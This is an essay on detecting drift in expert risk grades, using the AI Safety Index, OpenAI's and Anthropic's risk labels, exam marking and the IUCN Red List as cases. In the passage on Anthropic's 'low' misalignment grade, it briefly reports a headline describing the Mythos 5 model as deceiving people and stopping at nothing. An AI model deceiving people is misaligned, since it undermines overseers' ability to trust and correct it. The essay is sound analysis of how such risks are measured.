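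Feedback can also reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge the colour of dots, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. Partway through, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study, but with feedback they called fewer blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so the effect came mainly from a shift in their cut-point.

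Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say "yes". This fits earlier research in which people searching simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives missed a much larger share of them when only 2% of bags contained a weapon than when half did.

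In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category when they then did it without feedback. A habit from one task carried over to the next, and the same could happen to experts who move between panels.

Experts on AI risk seldom get feedback, and the feedback they do get tends to make high grades look too high. If a system graded "high" causes no harm for a year, the grade looks like a false alarm, even if it was right. A near-disaster involving a system graded "low" may go unnoticed. If experts respond to such feedback as Lyu's participants did, they will become more lenient, but this is speculative because nobody in these experiments was grading AI systems.

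### Examiners who become stricter or more lenient

Exam marking provides better evidence of drift among trained raters. Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who marked the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. At the end, the raters re-marked work from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first, though they had the same training and used the same scale throughout.

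George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird (2011) studied the examiners who marked England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant drift overall, but individual examiners' strictness varied over time.

The two results are compatible, because some examiners may become stricter while others become more lenient. In a large group, most of these changes cancel out. Suppose each rater's strictness shifts at random, with a standard deviation of half a grade. The average of 500 raters will typically shift by about 0.02 of a grade, while the average of seven will shift by about 0.19. AI panels are usually closer to seven members, so their grades can drift even if experts in general are not becoming stricter or more lenient.

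### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* grades companies' safety practices, not the risk from their models, but it has applied much the same report card repeatedly, which makes it a useful case of drift. The Future of Life Institute says that its largely stable indicators allow readers to track how each company's practices change. Here are three editions, with the companies that appear in all of them:

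| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence up to | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
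| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade in each domain they know well, out of six domains such as risk assessment and governance. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

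Anthropic's gain of 0.02 between the two summers is too small to be meaningful. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a grade by a single step, such as from B to B+, the company's overall score changes by about 0.02. Only four people served on all three panels. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether those four changed their minds.

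### How letters become numbers

In all three editions, an A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as 0, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. The overall letters match the scores if the institute rounds down. Anthropic has therefore stayed at C+ with scores much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). If six reviewers gave a B− and a seventh gave a C+, the average would be 2.64, and the published letter would be a C+.

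Rounding down can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03, which took it just below the cut-point. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its letter grade stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in the text above the table.

Scores near the bottom of the scale are especially unstable. Neighbouring grades are usually 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but D− and F are 0.7 apart. On a panel of seven, one reviewer who changes a C to a C− lowers the domain score by 0.04, while one who changes a D− to an F lowers it by 0.10. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55.

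### Did the companies change, or the grading?

Anthropic's steady total conceals larger changes in its domain grades:

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A− | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | A− | B+ |

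Some of these changes were clearly caused by the company's conduct. Anthropic began training its models on users' conversations by default in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute says this contributed to Anthropic's lower winter score for current harms.

The fall in Anthropic's governance grade, from A− to B−, is harder to explain, because the winter edition credits the company with better governance for sharing more details of its whistleblowing policy. The grade may have fallen because the institute moved companies' lobbying on AI safety laws from governance, where it counted in summer 2025, to information sharing. Anthropic had been relatively supportive of such laws, so the move probably removed one of its strengths from the governance grade. Over the same period, OpenAI's governance grade rose from C− to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D to C−. The winter edition advises both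 companies to lobby less against state laws, so the move may have removed one of their weaknesses.

The winter edition also dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. It added three indicators on voluntary commitments. One checks whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that had never supported such a ban could therefore lose marks without changing its position.

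The six risk assessment indicators hardly changed across the three editions, apart from a small change to one title, but the companies' grades still moved together. From summer to winter 2025, all seven companies graded in both editions scored higher in this domain, by 0.84 points on average. By summer 2026, grades had fallen for six of the eight companies in the winter edition, stayed the same for one and risen only for Meta.

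Most companies' scores rose together and then fell together, so a change in the panel's standards is at least as plausible as a change in so many companies' practices. Some companies did improve in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI and Z.ai revealed more about their assessments. But DeepSeek's score for risk assessment rose from 0 to 1.00 although its flagship model was still R1 and the winter edition still advised it to publish basic evaluations of its models. Anthropic's score rose from 2.5 to 3.18 even though it had stopped running a trial, which the reviewers had praised, of whether its model helps people plan biological attacks.

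Improving the method can also make grades from different rounds harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in summer 2025 that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which face binding rules at home and so have less reason to regulate themselves. In winter it gave reviewers an explanation of those rules. Z.ai and DeepSeek then gained 0.50 and 0.65 points overall, while the other five companies gained 0.11 on average. Two new reviewers also joined, including the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the explanation may not account for the whole rise. If the new grades are fairer, the old ones were too low, and the rise shows little about how the companies changed.

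The evidence needed to meet an anchor can change as technology advances. In summer 2025, an A for risk assessment required "very high confidence that dangerous capabilities would be detected in time" to prevent significant harm, and a C required moderate confidence. Tests that provide high confidence for a weak model may provide little for a much stronger one. A company could therefore keep the same tests and deserve a lower grade each year, even if reviewers became no stricter.

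Disclosure also affects the scores, because reviewers mostly see what companies choose to publish. The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator. Anthropic did not answer the survey in summer 2025 but answered the next two. Meta skipped both surveys in 2025 and answered in 2026, when its score rose. xAI answered both in 2025 but not in 2026, when its score fell by almost half.

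Companies also have an incentive to make changes that raise their Index scores. The summer 2025 edition lists ways for each company to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort", such as publishing its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its policy. This is a real improvement, but if companies choose improvements because they are easy and visible, their scores may rise faster than their safety.

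### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons within an edition are the most reliable, because every company is graded on the same indicators at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked first, second and third in all three editions, at least 0.23 points apart, so their order probably doesn't depend on who was on the panel.

Facts can be compared over time more reliably than grades. As of the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model helps people plan biological attacks. In the next two editions, no company had run such a trial for its flagship model. Readers can recognize this decline in testing whatever grades the reviewers gave.

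Large changes in a company's rank are also informative, because a stricter panel would not easily explain why one company fell much further than most. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and its score fell by 0.52, compared with an average fall of 0.17 for the seven companies in the table. But its governance and information-sharing grades both fell, and these depend heavily on what a company discloses, so xAI's lower score may reflect how little it disclosed as much as how it behaved.

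None of these comparisons measures risk. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 report opens with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. If Anthropic's models are much more capable than they were a year earlier and its practices are about as good as they were then, the danger from its models may well have grown while the company's score stayed the same.

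### OpenAI's missing "medium"

In April 2025, OpenAI cut the risk scale in its *Preparedness Framework* from four grades to two. The first version, from December 2023, used low, medium, high and critical. The new version kept only High and Critical because, OpenAI said, the other two had played no operational part in its work.

In December 2024, OpenAI graded its model o1 "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, it reported that o3, a newer model, had not reached High in any category. "Below High" includes everything that would previously have been low or medium, so the change from "medium" to "below High" doesn't show that the danger had fallen. OpenAI had also graded o1 "medium" for persuasion, but it then stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so that grade disappeared without any finding that the risk had changed.

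OpenAI also changed how it uses the "High" grade. Under the first version, it graded models before and after safeguards, and could release only those graded medium or lower after safeguards. Under the second version, the grade describes the model's capability, and OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in July 2025, might therefore have counted as "medium" after safeguards under the old rules. A single chart of OpenAI's grades from 2023 onwards would mix these two measurements.

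OpenAI can also relax the requirements attached to a grade without redefining the grade. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute point out that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. They also criticise Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development. Companies have less reason to avoid assigning a grade with lighter consequences, so it may become more common even if the models are no more dangerous. Heavier consequences would have the opposite effect.

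### Anthropic's step from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept the same labels but moved its grade from one to the next. It rated the risk "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, then raised the misalignment grade to "low" in its August *Risk Report*. It used "low" again in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

These grades are for different models. The July grade was for Opus 5, the August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and the September grade was for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 already existed in July, so "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Mythos 5 could both have been correct at the same time. Reading the three documents as a record of rising risk assumes that the models are comparable.

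New evidence probably contributed to Anthropic raising its risk grade from "very low". ITmedia's headline about the August report describes Mythos 5 as deceiving people and stopping at nothing, which suggests that the model's behaviour was one reason. But the grade also depends on how well Anthropic expects its own protections to work, so the company could have raised it because it trusted them less. It could also have decided that "very low" sounded too reassuring for evidence it already had.

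The labels can't resolve this because they are words without probability bands. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* similarly criticize Anthropic's safety framework and recommend replacing its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### The IPCC's "burning embers"

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer. Since 2001, the IPCC has used a diagram known as the "burning embers" to show how much warming makes different kinds of risk moderate or high. Later reports have generally put high risk at lower temperatures. For large and abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the 2014 report put high risk at around 4°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and the IPCC's 2018 special report put it at 2.5°C. The risk from 3°C of warming would therefore have been graded below "high" in 2014 but "high" in 2018.

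New evidence probably caused much of this change. The 2018 report cited new observations and models of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report says more generally that risks become high at lower levels of warming than the IPCC had previously judged. It attributes the change in judgment to recently observed impacts, a better understanding of the processes involved, and new knowledge of how exposed and vulnerable people and ecosystems are.

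However, the colours are expert judgements, and the experts and definitions have changed. The 2014 report gave the colours more specific criteria and added purple for very high risk. Zinta Zommers and colleagues reviewed the diagrams in 2020 and attributed the rising risk levels to accumulating evidence. But they called for the experts' judgements to be elicited more explicitly and systematically, so that the reports would be easier to compare.

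If each report's team had weighed its evidence without bias, later evidence should have raised the thresholds about as often as it lowered them, because the team would already have allowed for whatever it could foresee. The thresholds have mostly fallen, which suggests that the earlier teams understated the risk or that the later ones were stricter. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) favour the first explanation, and argue that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". But there have been only a few reports, and they share much of their evidence, so the pattern could also be chance. If the 2018 team had graded the 2014 evidence as well, the result would have shown how much of the fall from 4°C to 2.5°C was due to the ice sheet research and how much to the people judging it.

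## How can a change in risk be told from a change in grading?

When a panel grades an AI system higher than it did last year, it can regrade a reference case to check whether its own standards have changed. A reference case is a fixed, fully described item, such as the complete evidence file on an older system, that the panel grades in every round. The organisers mix a few of these into each batch without marking them, so that the experts treat them like any other file.

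Some experts should also stay on the panel from one round to the next, so that the organisers can tell new members' strictness from a shift in everyone's standards. The organisers should number each version of the anchors and publish that number with the grade. Whenever they revise the scale, the panel should grade the same items on both the old and new versions in the same round.

Suppose a regulator lowers the threshold for grade 4 from 5% to 3%. Last year, 12 of 50 systems were graded 4 or 5 on the old scale. This year, 21 are graded 4 or 5 on the new scale, but only 15 would be on the old scale. The new threshold therefore explains six of the nine extra systems, and only the other three could reflect higher risk or stricter experts. If the experts give probabilities, the organisers can work out the grades on both scales themselves.

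### Subtracting the drift

Suppose ten experts grade a system in two rounds, along with ten reference cases:

| | Mean grade, round 1 | Mean grade, round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 2.4 | 3.1 | +0.7 |
| Reference cases | 2.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Apparent real change | | | +0.3 |

The reference cases are the same as before, so the rise of 0.4 in their grades suggests that the panel has become stricter. If it has become equally strict about the system, about 0.3 of the 0.7 rise in the system's grade reflects a real increase in risk.

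That 0.3 may still be due to chance. To check, the organisers can take the change in each expert's grade for the system and subtract the average change in that expert's grades for the reference cases. If the ten experts' results have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the risk may not have risen at all. With the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would exclude zero only with about 40 experts or more. It would still leave out the error from the choice of reference cases, since grades for a different ten cases might have drifted by a different amount.

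Subtraction also works only if a change in strictness moves every grade equally. In the latent-variable model described earlier, with cut-points at −2, 0, 2 and 4, an increase in strictness of about 0.8 moves the mean grade of a typical reference case from 2.5 to 2.9. The same increase moves a system near the top of the scale only from 4.68 to 4.84. Subtracting 0.4 from that rise would make the system appear to have become safer. The reference cases should therefore cover the whole scale, and organisers should compare each system with cases with similar grades.

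Experts may recognise a reference case and repeat their old grade. Suppose three of the ten do this, while the other seven raise their grades for the reference cases by an average of 0.57. The panel's average rise is then 0.4, but its standards have moved by 0.57 if those three have become stricter by the same amount about everything else. Subtracting 0.57 instead of 0.4 would leave only 0.13 of the system's rise. Organisers can make reference cases harder to recognise by removing names and dates, and can replace a few in each round.

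The risk of an old case can also change over time. An AI system that writes convincing fraudulent emails becomes more dangerous if criminals build better tools around it, and less dangerous if companies stop relying on passwords. Part of the 0.4 would then be a real change in risk, which the subtraction wrongly removes. The file can include an instruction to assume the attackers and defences of a given date, but experts may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since.

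Two kinds of reference case can help organisers tell a change in risk from a change in grading. If a fictional file states that the probability of harm is 3%, a change in its grade shows that the experts are using the scale differently. The grade of a file that contains only evidence can also change because the experts' beliefs about AI have changed. When only the second kind of grade rises, the organisers should ask the experts what they have learned before treating the rise as drift in grading.

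### Adding the round to the rater model

The same reasoning extends the latent-variable model for several raters to several rounds:

P(grade of item i by rater j in round t ≤ k) = logistic(cₖ − θᵢₜ − sⱼ − dₜ)

Here θᵢₜ is the item's risk in round t, sⱼ is the rater's usual strictness, and dₜ is the extra strictness of the whole panel in that round. Setting d to zero in round 1 fixes the starting point. But adding 1 to d₂ and subtracting 1 from every item's risk in round 2 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ratings of new systems can't distinguish a change in risk from a change in the panel's strictness, however many ratings there are.

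Reference cases separate a change in risk from a change in grading because the analyst can require each case to have the same θ in both rounds. Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten reference cases have the same risk. The grades in the example then imply that the panel's strictness rose by about 0.8 and the system's risk by about 0.6. Under the panel's original standards, the system's mean grade would have risen from 2.4 to 2.7, which agrees with the subtraction.

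Experts who serve in both rounds provide another kind of link between the rounds. If the analyst assumes that their strictness hasn't changed, differences between their grades and the newcomers' show how strict the newcomers are. But if the returning experts have all become stricter, their grades look like those of a stable panel grading more dangerous systems.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, shows how a change of raters can hide an improvement. Reviewers at one firm scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings from every batch. A second joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on, giving scores that were on average 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's for the same batches. The average score rose by only 0.002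 standard deviations a month before adjustment for the reviewers, but by 0.102 after it. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment.

If the second reviewer had replaced the first instead of joining her, nobody could have told whether a change in scores came from his strictness or from a worse agent. Even with the overlap, one number doesn't describe his strictness well, because the gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches. It was 1.40 for the agent's delays in answering but 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. He was also less likely than the first reviewer to report a critical failure. A panel grading AI systems should therefore choose reference cases for each kind of harm it grades, because experts may become stricter about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons.

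Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agent improved or both reviewers became more lenient. They could have tested this by having the reviewers re-score some old recordings. They did have outside evidence, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Panels that grade rare harms have no such record, so they need reference cases more.

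Graders can also become stricter or more lenient within a round, as people rating smells did in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Organisers should therefore spread the reference cases through the batch and vary their positions.

### How exams are linked from year to year

Exam boards face the same problem when they set a new paper each year. In the simplest form of linking, this year's paper repeats some of last year's questions. Suppose pupils average 14 out of 20 on the repeated questions in both years, but their average on the rest of the paper falls from 28 to 25 out of 40. The two groups seem equally able, so the new questions are probably about 3 points harder, and the board can adjust the scores.

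Repeating last year's questions isn't enough if people mark the answers, because stricter markers will give lower marks on those questions and make this year's pupils look weaker. This year's markers therefore also re-score some of last year's answers, a method called trend scoring. Liao, in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, found large errors when the link between years relied on repeated written questions without re-scoring the old answers. For risk grades, the panel has to regrade the old evidence files, because asking the same question about a new system would not reveal a change in grading.

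The choice of old cases to regrade can make a panel's standards seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose a panel graded 900 systems "low" and 100 "high". Second raters in the same round changed 5% of the "low" grades and 45% of the "high" ones, which is 45 systems in each direction. A year later, the organisers pick 100 old systems from each grade, and a panel with the same standards regrades them. It changes 5 of the "low" grades and 45 of the "high" ones. The share of "high" grades falls from 50% to 30%, so the panel seems to have become much more lenient.

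Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in a large simulation. When the organisers chose equal numbers of cases from each grade to regrade, the usual statistical tests found drift far too often where there was none. The remedy is to group the cases by original grade and compare each group's new grades with second grades from the original round. In the example, 5% and 45% changed both times, so there is no sign of drift. With this method, the average rate of false alarms was about 2% or lower, however the cases were chosen. The method requires a second set of ratings from the first round, so an AI panel has to plan for it from the start.

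Choosing cases in proportion to their original grades also avoids the false drift, but the sample may include hardly any with the highest grades. America's National Assessment of Educational Progress uses a compromise, partly to get enough answers with rare scores. An AI panel that seldom uses "critical" would probably need to do the same.

Linking assumes that the shared items are as hard as before and test the same abilities as the rest of the exam. A leaked question breaks the first assumption, because pupils do better on it without knowing more. Old AI systems used as reference cases could break the second if new systems introduce dangers that the old ones never had. A panel might grade chatbots as it did before but have become more lenient about agents that act on their own, so the set of reference cases has to grow as the technology changes.

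### The Red List's reasons for change

Conservation scientists already record why risk grades change. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) places species in categories from Least Concern to Extinct. When IUCN revised its criteria in 2001, it said it intended to keep them stable so that people could detect genuine changes in species' status.

Each time assessors review a species, they record why its category changed. BGCI's *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), from the charity Botanic Gardens Conservation International, divide changes into two groups:

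- Genuine changes happened either since the previous assessment or since the first one.
- Non-genuine changes come from new information, a misreading of the criteria, incorrect earlier data, a new classification of species, revised criteria or some other reason.

Assessors also record when a species stays in the same category but qualifies under a different criterion.

Most changes of category may not reflect a change in risk. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues explain in *Measuring trends in extinction risk* that simple comparisons of the first three assessments of the world's birds would have been misleading, because most changes came from better knowledge, new classifications, revised criteria or other reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

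News reports can still mix changes in risk with changes in grading. In 2025, Down To Earth's *Global warming, deforestation driving ice-dependent species towards extinction, IUCN warns* reported that 61% of bird species were in decline, compared with 44% in 2016. But the slides for BirdLife's *2025 IUCN Red List Update* (2025) attribute changes in population trends since 2016 "largely" to better knowledge, such as data on forest loss. Some of the species newly counted as declining may therefore have already been declining in 2016.

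To measure real trends, researchers revise the earlier categories, which they call back-casting. They assume that a species has always belonged in its current category unless there is evidence of a genuine change. They then calculate the Red List Index:

index = 1 − (sum of the species' weights) / (weight for Extinct × number of species)

The usual weights run from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for Extinct. Suppose assessors listed ten species as Vulnerable (weight 2) in 2016 and moved four of them to Endangered (weight 3) in 2026. The index falls from 0.60 to 0.52. But if a new survey shows that three of the four were already Endangered in 2016, the index for 2016 is corrected to 0.54, and the fall shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02.

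These weights treat every step between categories as equal, although some steps represent a much larger change in extinction risk than others. Butchart and colleagues also describe weights based on extinction risk, which are 0.0005 for Near Threatened, 0.005 for Vulnerable, 0.05 for Endangered and 0.5 for Critically Endangered. If one species moves from Endangered to Critically Endangered while another improves from Vulnerable to Near Threatened, the two changes cancel out with equal steps, but the first counts 100 times as much as the second with the risk-based weights. Researchers mostly use equal steps because otherwise the index would depend almost entirely on species that enter or leave the Critically Endangered category.

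Back-casting can erase real changes that nobody noticed at the time, and the Government of Canada's *Global trends in bird species survival indicator* warns that the method may be uncertain in some cases. Back-casting starts from the assumption that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. This assumption suits a tree species better than an AI system that its developer updates every month. A panel grading AI systems should revise an old grade only if it can show that the system already had the newly discovered property when it was graded. The panel should also keep the original grade on record so that outsiders can check the revision.

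### A change record for an AI system

An AI system can become more or less dangerous without a new model, because its tools, safeguards and users also change. A useful record would describe each change separately:

| What changed | Example | Type of change | What the panel does with the earlier grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer installs a new version | Real | Keeps it |
| Tools | The system can now run programs on its own | Real | Keeps it |
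| Safeguards | The developer removes a filter | Real | Keeps it |
| Deployment | Access expands from 200 testers to the public | Real | Keeps it |
| Outside world | Power companies repair a weakness that attackers used | Real | Keeps it |
| Knowledge | A test finds a flaw that the safeguards had from the start | Not real | Revises it back to the release date |
| Evidence file | The file gave the wrong result for a test | Not real | Corrects it |
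| Scale | Grade 4 now starts at 3% instead of 5% | Not real | Adds a grade on the new scale |
| Panel | A stricter expert joins | Not real | Keeps it, and adjusts the comparison |

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" would be much easier to interpret with a record of the type of change behind it. The panel, not the developer, should decide the type, because a developer would rather report that a test had revealed an old problem than that its latest update had made the system more dangerous. The record should also list changes that leave the grade the same, since better safeguards may offset the added risk from a more capable model.

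When several things change at once, the panel can grade each combination of old and new. Suppose the panel puts the risk at 2% with the old model and old safeguards, 6% with only the new model, 1% with only the new safeguards, and 3% with both. If the record lists the model first, the model adds four percentage points and the safeguards remove three. If it lists the safeguards first, they remove one point and the model adds two. In either order, the new model triples the risk and the new safeguards halve it, so ratios describe these changes better than differences.

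Even a careful log can omit important changes. The firm that Zhang and Esposito studied made three updates that could affect its interviewing agent's behaviour. The largest jump in the agent's adjusted scores came in late May, about seven weeks after the first update and well before the other two, and no logged change explains it. The firm may have changed settings stored outside the code, the supplier may have altered the model without changing its name, or different people may have applied for jobs. A log should therefore record the exact version of the model, the settings outside the code and the mix of users.

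A grade should also come with an expiry date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the biggest change they saw around an update. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and applies to one agent, but it suggests that a yearly grade may be out of date for most of the year.

### The cost of checking

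Grading reference cases takes expert time. If each evidence file takes an expert one day to grade, ten experts need a total of 120 working days to grade twelve systems, and ten reference cases would add another 100. If each expert grades only three of the ten cases, with the cases spread evenly, the extra work falls to 30 days and the panel still covers every case, but the estimate of drift becomes less precise.

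Each old case may not need many ratings. Liao found that using one person to re-score old exam answers gave similar results to using two. Experts on AI risk probably disagree more than trained exam markers, so a panel should test whether one rater is enough before relying on one.

Drift may also be too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's summary of published research, reports that drift over three rounds of exams changed pupils' scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. But a panel grading AI risk has far fewer raters to average out individual changes, and it can't know that its drift is small without checking. A panel short of money could reasonably concentrate its reference cases around the cut-point that triggers the most important decision.

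### Do fixed scales preserve old mistakes?

Keeping a scale fixed makes its grades comparable over time, but it also keeps any bad definitions. If "severe" covers too wide a range of losses, the grades will hide important differences for as long as that definition is used. An institution might then defend a bad scale to avoid breaking the trend.

The Red List deals with this by separating the scale from the instructions for using it. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the categories and criteria haven't changed since 2001, while the guidelines have had 16 updates. These have clarified, for example, how thoroughly people must search before they declare a species extinct. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) include a summary of the changes. An AI scale could similarly keep a grade defined as "a 1% to 5% chance within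 a year" while updating the advice on which tests are good evidence for it. But new advice can also shift the grades, so it needs a version number and a check against the reference cases.

Major changes to the Red List criteria require strong evidence. A new criterion needs both a causal and a statistical link to extinction, and each threat category must still imply about the same overall level of risk. Akçakaya and colleagues know of no published proposal for a major change that meets all their conditions. They consider the Red List well supported, but many of them help to run it. A critic could also say that their conditions are too demanding.

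Tests on past cases can reveal whether a scale is mistaken. In one study that Akçakaya and colleagues describe, assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using data from before the extinction. They put the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones, although assessors interpreted the same evidence very differently. The test excludes species already publicly declared threatened, because the warning might have saved them. AI panels would likewise need to exclude systems whose developers added safeguards in response to a high grade.

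Reference cases can't replace such a test, because their grades only need to stay the same between rounds, even if they are wrong. A panel that grades everything half a level too low in both rounds will still measure the change in risk correctly.

The Red List criteria also went through about a decade of drafting, testing and revision before they stabilized. Most AI risk scales are a few years old, and nobody has tested them on a comparable record of outcomes, so it is too early to make their definitions permanent. Institutions can revise the definitions without losing the trend if they keep the old evidence files and have the panel regrade those files under each new version.
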